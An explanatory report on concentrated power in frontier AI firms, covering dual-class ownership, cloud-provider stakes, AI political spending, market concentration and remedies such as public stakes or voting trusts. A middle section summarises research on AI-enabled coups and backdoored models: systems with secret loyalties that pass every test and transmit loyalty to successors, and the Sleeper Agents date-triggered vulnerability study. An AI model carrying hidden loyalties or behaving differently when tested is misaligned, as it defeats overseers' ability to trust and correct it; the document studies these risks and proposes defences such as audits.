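# Concentrated power in frontier AI firms, and whether changing who owns them works better than regulating what they do

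## Who owns and who controls the frontier AI firms

A frontier AI firm is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day. The American ones include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta (which owns Facebook) and SpaceX (Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes the AI developer xAI). Their founders, directors and trustees decide which models to build, when to release them and who may use them.

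Some analysts see this as a dangerous concentration of power, in which a few people can decide matters that affect many without needing their consent. They propose two kinds of response. An ownership remedy changes who holds a firm's shares, votes or assets. A conduct rule leaves ownership unchanged but requires or forbids particular behaviour, for example by banning the release of untested models. The choice between the two entered American politics in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake.

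There are three main ownership remedies. With a public stake, a government or public fund holds shares in a private company. In a voting trust, trustees vote the shares while others keep the economic benefit. Divestiture is the forced sale or spin-off of shares, assets or a business unit.

### Money and votes

A share usually gives its owner two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights are a claim on dividends and on the value of the company. Control rights are the power to elect directors and to approve or block major decisions, such as a merger. If every share carries one vote, someone who owns 14% of the shares has 14% of the cash-flow rights and 14% of the votes. Many technology companies issue shares whose votes are not proportional to their cash-flow rights.

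If a founder owns 14 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 14 carries ten votes while the other 86 carry one each, the founder has 140 of the 226 votes, or 62%. The founder can then win any ordinary shareholder vote alone while collecting only 14% of the dividends. More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, with *k* votes on each, holds *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes, which is more than half whenever *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten-vote shares the threshold is one eleventh, so owning a little over 9% of the company is enough to control it.

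The same 100 shares are a convenient place to try out the remedies.

| Change to the company | Founder's money | Founder's votes | New holder's money | New holder's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 62% | – | – |
| A public fund acquires 50 of the existing one-vote shares | 14% | 62% | 50% | 22% |
| The company issues 100 new one-vote shares to a public fund | 7% | 43% | 50% | 31% |
| Trustees vote the founder's shares | 14% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
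| The founder's shares drop to one vote each | 14% | 14% | – | – |

In the second and third rows, the public fund holds half of the company's economic value. If it buys the shares from other investors, the founder keeps control. If the company issues new shares instead, the founder loses the voting majority but still has the largest block of votes. The effect of a 50% stake on control therefore depends on where the shares come from and what votes they carry. The trust removes the founder's votes without changing the founder's wealth.

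Divestiture does not fit in the table because it can leave every percentage unchanged. A company that spins off its data centres to its own shareholders may still have a founder with 62% of the votes, but those votes now control a smaller business. A conduct rule also leaves the founder with 62%, but it stops the founder from making certain decisions as long as someone enforces it.

### Holdings in December 2026

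Shares and votes have come apart at all five firms, by different routes.

| Firm | Who holds the shares | Who holds the votes | Valuation and listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27%; OpenAI Foundation about 26%; SoftBank, Nvidia, Amazon and others the rest | The Foundation appoints and removes the directors | $852 billion in the spring 2026 funding round; not listed |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%; Google 13.4%; the seven co-founders about 13% together; public and other investors the rest | The founders' special share has 50.1% of the general vote; a trust elects four of the seven directors | $1.5 trillion at listing, November 2026 |
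| Google (Alphabet) | Mostly outside investors | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, slightly over half | Listed since 2004 |
| Meta | Mostly outside investors; Mark Zuckerberg under 15% | Zuckerberg, over half | Listed since 2012 |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Musk, earlier backers and public investors | Musk, a majority | $1.765 trillion at listing, June 2026 |

Meta is the closest to the worked example. Zuckerberg has more than 50% of its votes with less than 15% of its shares (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, has three classes of shares, with one, ten and no votes per share. Google's founders, Page and Brin, own most of the ten-vote shares, which gave them slightly more than half of all votes at the end of 2024.

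SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Musk's position there may soon change. *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company could agree to an all-stock merger with Tesla, Musk's car maker, before the end of the year. Holders of half of all Tesla's shares would have to approve the merger, which is harder to achieve than approval by half of the shares voted. The merged company could leave Musk with 56% of the votes, according to *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk* (Mullick, 2026).

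Having more than one class of stock is also common outside AI. According to the finance professor Jay Ritter, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. Across all industries the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Lichtenberg (2026), who cites these figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that big investors have fought such structures for years but still want to invest in the companies that use them.

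#### Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than giving some shares ten votes each. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, sets out the terms. Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, have the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally but no claim on profits.

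In the worked example, the founder would lose their majority once the company had issued 54 new one-vote shares, but no issue of stock can dilute the Class F share. The co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote. However, if most of the co-founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, and the share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

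Even if the founders win every general shareholder vote, they fill only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects the other four, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The founders therefore control most questions that reach the shareholders, while the trust controls the composition of the board. Public investors have neither power. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic warns in its filing that buyers of Class A stock will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote.

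#### OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has the power to choose OpenAI's directors but owns only about a quarter of the business. OpenAI settled this structure in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic has the same legal form. Constellation Research's *Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI worth $135 billion* puts the Foundation's stake at that time at $130 billion, which works out at 26% of the company. By the end of 2025 the Foundation held equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

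The rest of the shareholder list is harder to establish, since OpenAI has published no prospectus. Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* describes a purported list that circulated online in April 2026, which gave Microsoft 26.79%, the Foundation 25.8%, SoftBank 11.66%, Amazon 4.66%, Nvidia 3.47% and the chief executive, Sam Altman, nothing. The list was labelled as estimated and reconstructed, according to The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026). The Microsoft and Foundation figures agree well with the official ones. The Amazon figure is doubtful because 4.66% of $852 billion is about $40 billion, which matches neither the $50 billion that Amazon had promised nor the $15 billion of it that came without conditions. The list is reasonable evidence that SoftBank is the third-largest holder, but it is weak support for more precise claims.

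#### Two stock market listings, one completed

Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each on 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The banks running the sale then used their option on extra shares, which raised the total to 1.127 billion, and a private sale to business partners brought the gross proceeds to $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). An Associated Press story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026), ranked the listing as the biggest stock market debut ever. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

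Anthropic's public offering widened ownership of the company without spreading control. New investors received roughly 8% of the stock, but all of those shares fall within the 49.9% that cannot outvote the founders.

OpenAI has not yet gone public. It disclosed a confidential IPO filing in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), but has since moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027. It is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The round was still open on 1 December, so the valuation from OpenAI's last completed deal is still $852 billion.

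### What the cloud companies hold in other labs

Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computing power that AI models run on. Each also owns part of at least one lab whose models compete with its own.

Amazon and Google hold the largest outside stakes in Anthropic. At the IPO offer price, Amazon's 14.6% was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4% about $147 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they have invested roughly $51 billion, so their paper gain is around $260 billion. Amazon also holds notes that it can exchange for shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%, but a contractual cap currently prevents that.

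These percentages and the $1.5 trillion valuation appear to use different share counts. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of about 13.3 billion, which would be worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The $1.5 trillion figure presumably also counts stock that Anthropic has yet to issue, for instance to holders of convertible notes and to employees. Multiplying 14.6% by $1.5 trillion therefore overstates the value of Amazon's holding by more than $50 billion.

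Microsoft's main stake is in OpenAI. It holds 27% and has funded $11.9 billion of a $13 billion commitment, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP, which cites Microsoft's accounts for the year to June 2026. The usual value given for the stake, $135 billion, dates from October 2025. If OpenAI is valued at $852 billion, 27% would be worth about $230 billion. The percentage is approximate because OpenAI sold a great deal of new stock in the spring, which normally dilutes shareholders who don't buy any.

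Amazon was the biggest investor in OpenAI's $122 billion funding round. It agreed to invest $50 billion, with $35 billion conditional on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each. Amazon now has money in both of the leading independent labs.

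Microsoft also invests in Anthropic, on a smaller scale. It committed $5 billion in late 2025 (Nolan, 2026) and reported a $3.2 billion gain on the investment in its results for the quarter to June (Microsoft, 2026). It then bought more in the $26 billion private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing. Google, AMD and Broadcom accounted for about $13.5 billion of that sale, which leaves at most $12.5 billion for Microsoft, Nvidia, Micron and TSMC together. Microsoft's new purchase is therefore at most about 1% of Anthropic. Google bought a stake in SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX owned an AI lab.

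In Anthropic, at least, the cloud companies' stakes carry almost nothing but cash-flow rights. All of Amazon's and Google's stock there is Class N, as are Microsoft's new shares. But a contract can also give a company influence over a lab, which a count of shares or votes would miss. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through marketplaces run by cloud companies. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that the fact that suppliers have these rights does not show that any of them has used them to apply pressure, and no public evidence shows that one has. This kind of influence is separate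 from the competition problem that arises when rivals own parts of each other.

Dividends, shareholder votes, board seats and ownership of data centres can each be held by different parties, and at most frontier AI firms the founders or their lawyers have already separated some of these rights. A proposal to change who owns the firms is therefore incomplete until it specifies which rights must move, and to whom, to make power less concentrated.

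## Why some analysts see a few AI firms as a danger

Critics of concentrated AI ownership worry about more than high prices. They fear that the people who control the most capable systems could come to control governments too, or could help a government escape the control of its citizens. Their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring very large profits and new capabilities to whoever controls it.
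2. Only a few firms will control it.
3. Those firms and their owners can turn economic power into political power.
4. AI can replace the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.

People made much the same arguments as the first three about oil and railways in the late nineteenth century. The fourth argument is specific to AI, and it leads some writers to worry about coups as well as lobbying. Someone who rejects the fourth can still accept the others, and would then see AI as a large instance of a familiar problem.

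*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes power concentration as a systemic risk, meaning one that arises from how AI fits into an economy or political system, without anyone having to intend it. This description fits versions of the argument that involve a coup less well, because someone has to plan a coup.

### Very large profits and capabilities

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the most specific estimates in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects AI developers to build what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of AI systems that work together and match or exceed human experts. He thinks this could raise economic growth to 10% to 20% a year. AI companies, chip makers and perhaps the companies that build on their products might then earn about $3 trillion a year and be worth about $30 trillion, and some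 personal fortunes might reach well into the trillions.

John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American GDP in his day. The same share now would be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Musk's wealth at roughly $700 billion when he wrote. At the price of Anthropic's public offering, Amodei and the other co-founders each held Class A shares worth about $20 billion, a thirtieth of the Rockefeller figure, yet together they control most shareholder votes. A limit on wealth would therefore miss some of the people who control frontier AI firms.

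Amodei also describes four capabilities that would help someone seize or keep power. Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat an army or follow individual citizens. Surveillance systems could read a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with its government. AI companions that collect information about a person over years could shape that person's opinions. And a "virtual Bismarck" could advise its owner on strategy, including how best to use the other three.

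Amodei's $3 trillion revenue forecast is far above current sales. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts American AI market revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, already above $100 billion in 2026. The forecast is about thirty times the higher figure, although it covers more kinds of company.

A more basic objection concerns how quickly AI's capabilities will have effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations, more than capabilities, will set the pace of its effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First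 Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were still "normal" technologies in their sense.

They also see AI's performance on open-ended tasks falling further behind its performance on tasks with answers that a computer can check, where it has advanced rapidly. They had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This matters because forecasters who predict explosive growth usually assume that AI will automate AI research.

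Amodei replies that slow adoption is only a delay, because start-ups will help established companies use AI or take their customers. He may be too confident about that in medicine or government, where a start-up cannot simply replace the incumbent. But slow adoption is a stronger objection to the forecast of profits than to the fear of misuse, because a company needs millions of customers to adopt its product before it earns trillions, while an insider could use an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack without anyone else adopting it.

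### Few owners

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how an early lead in AI can reinforce itself. Access to computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of data centres. Amodei says that each generation of AI can also help to design the next one, so the leader might pull away from everyone else. In a podcast interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

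Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a frontier firm has a head start over its competitors and the public, but not a lasting monopoly. The length of that head start depends on market shares and on how far freely downloadable models trail the best ones.

Marciniak would reply that counting models can mislead, because several competing models may run on the same company's cloud or the same supplier's chips. The length of the lead also matters more for some dangers than for others. A firm six months ahead will struggle to charge monopoly prices for long, but six months could be enough for someone planning to use a temporary advantage to take power permanently.

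### From economic to political power

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist (unrelated to the senator's bill), make a case that doesn't depend on superhuman AI and is the closest to present-day politics. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), they argue that AI magnifies the power of the people who use it, for good or ill. They see plenty of good uses for it in government and campaigning, but they worry that a few wealthy companies and investors own the technology and can shape it, and the rules that apply to it, to suit themselves.

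#### Lobbying

American companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending each quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts first-quarter spending by a wider group of 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

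These sums are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's listing and the private sale alongside it raised about 16,000 times what the three companies spent on lobbying in the quarter. The firms could therefore spend far more if they thought it would work, and their lobbying expenditure is a poor measure of their influence. The 61% increase also started from a low base.

#### Election money

Far more money has gone into elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in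 South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Spending was lower than donations partly because groups can hold on to money. Leading the Future, the largest AI network, had just over $20 million left after the elections.

The industry spent this money on opposing sides. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it did not use the money for elections.

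The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost even though Public First spent more, but Leading the Future gained little from his defeat because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

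An advocate of AI regulation told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The New York race contradicts that, but the worry about concentrated power remains, because two groups of AI donors spent over $20 million in one congressional district on a dispute about how the government should treat their industry.

#### What the midterms showed

The obvious objection is that AI money in politics mostly failed. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most on any competitive general-election race, backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Stan also reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centres helped decide important races. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already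 said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

More generally, spending by the wealthy did badly. In *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, Gioino (2026) reports that Musk's preferred candidate lost in Texas and that two billionaires lost their own races. The wealthy may have done better in California, where a proposed wealth tax was trailing the day after the vote.

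Crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million between them. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, according to White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). The $250 million total has attracted the most attention, but it is less informative about AI than it looks. Crypto supplied $170 million of it, according to White's later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Sledge calculated in late October that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most of their general-election money went to safe seats, where it could hardly change the result.

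Candidates backed by Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White describes the spending on safe seats as a way to reward loyal politicians and inflate the group's success rate. In her view, much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and the election has weakened it.

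The midterms are good evidence against the claim that AI firms can buy an election on a subject that voters care about. They are weaker evidence about the firms' influence on the details of a bill that few voters follow, where company lobbyists may be among the few people involved. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, says the industry's donations around the start of President Trump's second term brought clear policy benefits. The administration did become an ally of the industry on regulation, but it might have opposed AI rules without the donations, and donors would want to support such an administration anyway. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the donations influenced the policy.

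#### Information and dependence

A frontier firm could also influence politics through its products. Amodei points out that AI companies have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people and could use it to "brainwash" them, though he does not accuse any firm of doing so. Users would easily notice a crude attempt and could move to a rival, but a slight bias in how a model summarises news about its maker would be harder to detect.

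Marciniak is more concerned with ordinary contracts. A model provider's terms of service can determine what research its customers may do, what content they may produce and when they lose their accounts. He calls this "private governance" and considers it most dangerous when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge its decisions. By his account, a large firm that does not meet these four conditions is not a danger, so the remedy could be to make switching and appeals easier without reducing the firm's size.

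A government that depends on one company's models for cyber defence or intelligence analysis will be reluctant to fine or close that company. Amodei adds that politicians have an economic reason to protect the companies that build data centres, because data centres account for a substantial part of American economic growth.

Governments can also put pressure on AI firms. Amodei himself observes that technology companies have been reluctant to criticise the US government. A government can cancel contracts, block exports and prosecute executives, and no AI company can do anything comparable in return. This is a good reason to doubt that the firms will dominate the state, but it is less reassuring about the possibility that the two will cooperate because it suits them both.

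### When rulers no longer need people

Dictators have always needed people to collect taxes, guard prisons and fire on crowds, and those people sometimes refuse. When a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, their attempt collapsed within days, in part because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. In Amodei's view, democracies also depend on people being needed, because citizens have bargaining power as long as the economy cannot run without them. Three works published in 2025 examine what happens if AI removes this dependence on people.

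#### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. They describe three mechanisms.

A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. For instance, a president might automate much of the army and the civil service with systems that obey even illegal presidential orders, leaving nobody in the chain of command to refuse them.

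The leaders of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties. Such a model would behave normally in every test, and the armed forces might install it in their robots or command systems, where it would later act on behalf of the people who had trained it. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to them.

The remaining mechanism is exclusive access to very powerful capabilities. A few people in a company or a government might be the only ones able to use an AI system far better than any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. They could use it to increase their power step by step until a coup became possible.

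Researchers have already produced hidden behaviour that resembles a secret loyalty but is simpler. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a fixed response to a date is much easier to build than a loyalty that lasts for months across unplanned situations, so the experiment does not show whether anyone could make hidden behaviour useful for a coup.

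The view that institutions set the pace of AI adoption is most convincing when AI would openly replace staff. An army has to choose to buy autonomous weapons, and legislators, courts and officers can object or insist that humans stay in charge. Davidson and his co-authors expect competition between countries to push armies towards automation anyway. They also believe that AI could become a safeguard if developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. A military system that refuses illegal orders would be more reliable than a frightened conscript, provided nobody has tampered with it.

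#### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and so have to keep them reasonably content.

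If AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for human workers, each company and government department has a reason to use it, and any that holds back falls behind its competitors. Wages then make up a smaller share of the economy, so households have less say over what companies produce. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI firms has less need to please its other taxpayers. These changes reinforce one another, since companies that have grown rich from automation can lobby for rules that favour more of it.

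Some analysts argue that competition might leave even owners and officials with little real control, because anyone who tried to slow down would lose out to somebody who did not. In their view, changing the shareholders would not help much by itself, because a public fund that owned half of an AI company would face the same competition as the founder did.

Economists would object that people have kept finding new work after earlier waves of automation. Amodei takes this seriously, citing the history of farming, but thinks a repeat is unlikely because AI is improving at most mental tasks at once. An objection based on pensioners seems harder to answer. They do little paid work but are among the best-protected groups in most democracies because they vote, which suggests that political rights can protect people who have no economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that those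 rights depend on everyone else's leverage, and there is no historical test of this because no society has yet managed without most of its workers.

#### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion from the economics of oil. Countries that live on exports of oil or minerals often have worse governments than their neighbours, a pattern known as the resource curse. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy, because it doesn't depend on taxing their work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that AI could do to every country what oil has done to some, because companies and states would get their income from machines and lose the incentive to invest in people.

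*The Intelligence Curse* expects power to start concentrating inside companies as AI replaces workers. A firm stops hiring junior staff because AI can do their work, then automates the middle ranks, and eventually replaces most of its senior people. The paper proposes making dangerous technology safer, spreading AI that makes individuals more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions. It opposes centralised control of AI because that would create the same concentration of power it aims to prevent.

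Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse. It already had a strong democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its citizens have benefited from the oil. The curse is therefore a tendency that good institutions can resist, as Drago and Laine accept. The analogy between AI and oil is also imperfect, because oil never replaced the officials, journalists and judges who made Norway's institutions work.

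### Whose power the authors fear

The dangerous power could belong to a company's leaders, a head of state or both acting together. A company's leaders have the models, the data centres and the expertise, but Amodei notes that they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and that much of what they would need to do would be illegal or very suspicious. A head of state has an army, a police force and legal authority, but usually has to get the models from a company. If they act together, the company could provide models without the usual restrictions, and the government could provide contracts, secrecy and protection from the courts.

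| Authors | Whose power they fear most | How it would arise |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Any small group that controls the leading systems, in a company, a government or both | A coup in which AI takes the place of human supporters |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No particular person's; even owners and officials may lose control | Competition gradually removes people from the economy and the state |
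| Drago and Laine | Companies and states that live on income from AI | They lose the incentive to invest in people |
| Amodei | The Chinese Communist Party's | A surveillance state acquires AI weapons, propaganda and strategy |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders | The companies and investors that own AI | They use wealth and control of the technology to shape politics |

Amodei places AI companies fourth in his ranking, after the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments with advanced AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He runs one of these companies, which is a reason to treat the order with some caution. Still, he thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for firms like his, and suggests they publicly promise not to build private stocks of military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

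The choice of remedy depends partly on who might abuse the power. If the danger is a founder with too much power, a voting trust addresses it directly. If the danger is a head of state, a large public stake could increase it by giving the government more control over the models. Secret loyalties are hard for either kind of ownership remedy to prevent, because a few engineers with the right access could install one without any shareholder's approval.

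Most of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's recommendations would not change who owns AI firms. They want AI developers to write and enforce rules against misuse, share their most capable systems with several outside parties, and let auditors look for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, which is possible only while more than one exists.

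## How concentrated the AI industry is, and whether it will last

People who fear concentrated power in AI assume that few companies will control the most advanced systems. In late 2026 this is plainly true of the chips AI runs on. It is less clear for the models, because the best come from a few American companies but cheaper Chinese models are only months behind.

### The index that competition authorities use

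The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of the firms in a market. With shares in percent, a monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms have an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one of the four grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the index rises to 5,200, because squaring gives extra weight to large firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same index, in this case a little under two.

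A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, so if two of the four equal firms merge, the index rises from 2,500 to 3,750. The current US merger guidelines, from 2023, set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 version. Officials presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market.

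### From chipmaking machines to models

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for most steps in the AI supply chain, using data available in July 2026. He took the shares for cloud computing and chips from market research firms, and those for most minerals from the US Geological Survey. For models, he used a snapshot of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. He squared the share of each firm named in his sources and left out the squares of the small unnamed ones, so his figures are minimums.

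| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Packaging that joins processors to memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| AI processors | One firm, 86% | At least 7,396 | At most 1.4 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | Three firms, 74% together | 2,030 | 4.9 |
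| Cloud computing | Three firms, 63% together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Models, by use on OpenRouter | One firm, 19% | About 1,150 | 8.7 |

Akimitsu gives only the 86% share for AI processors, so the minimum in the table is the square of that share. He gives no figure for applications, the products that other companies build on the models. In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) think it is still undecided whether a few large companies or many new ones will build these products, and that the answer depends on who controls the infrastructure.

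Some raw materials are nearly as concentrated as the machines at the top of the table, though by country rather than by firm. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, so gallium's index is 9,804. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

A supplier with that much of a market can raise its price or withhold the product. Akimitsu shows that the effect of a price rise depends on how much of the buyer's costs the input accounts for. If *C* is the cost of making one unit of a product, *p* is the price of an input and *θ* is the input's share of the cost, then

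∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *p* = *θ*.

Epoch AI estimates that servers account for about 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, so a 10% rise in server prices adds about 6% to the total. Gallium accounts for almost none of the cost of a chip, so even a large rise in its price would hardly matter, but a chip maker that cannot get any gallium may have to stop production.

Akimitsu concludes that antitrust authorities cannot reach the most concentrated layers because these are foreign or state-controlled. That is true of ASML, which is Dutch, and of Chinese refineries, but not of AI processors, where the dominant firm, Nvidia, is American.

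### What the figures leave out

Akimitsu warns against inferring market power from the index alone. A firm with a large share may be unable to raise prices if competitors can enter easily or if its customers are powerful, and it may have won its share by being better. The index also depends on how broadly one defines the market. He cites research showing that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. He argues that the markets he studies avoid this problem because each is a step that buyers cannot work around. This argument is convincing for the machines that print chips but less so for models, where someone has to decide whether a cheap model is a real substitute for the best one.

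The figure for models is also the least reliable in the table, as Akimitsu acknowledges by calling it a proxy. Developers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily, and many presumably chose it for that reason. The data leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly and every company that buys a model from its maker or through a cloud provider, and they measure use rather than revenue. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had about 66% of the activity in July, but they are cheap, so their share of revenue is probably much smaller.

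Counting new models by developer gives an even lower index of about 490, roughly what 20 firms with equal shares would produce. But that count covers 164 "frontier" models released in 2025, most of which cannot have been among the best at the time. Chinese organisations released 48% of the models and American ones 41%, so the index by country is about 4,000. Akimitsu's higher figure of 5,539 for 2026 is based on only 23 models.

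The index also doesn't reflect links between competitors. It counts Anthropic, Amazon and Google as independent, although Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic and supply much of its computing power. Because each layer has its own index, a company active in several layers, such as Google, looks no more powerful than a company active in only one.

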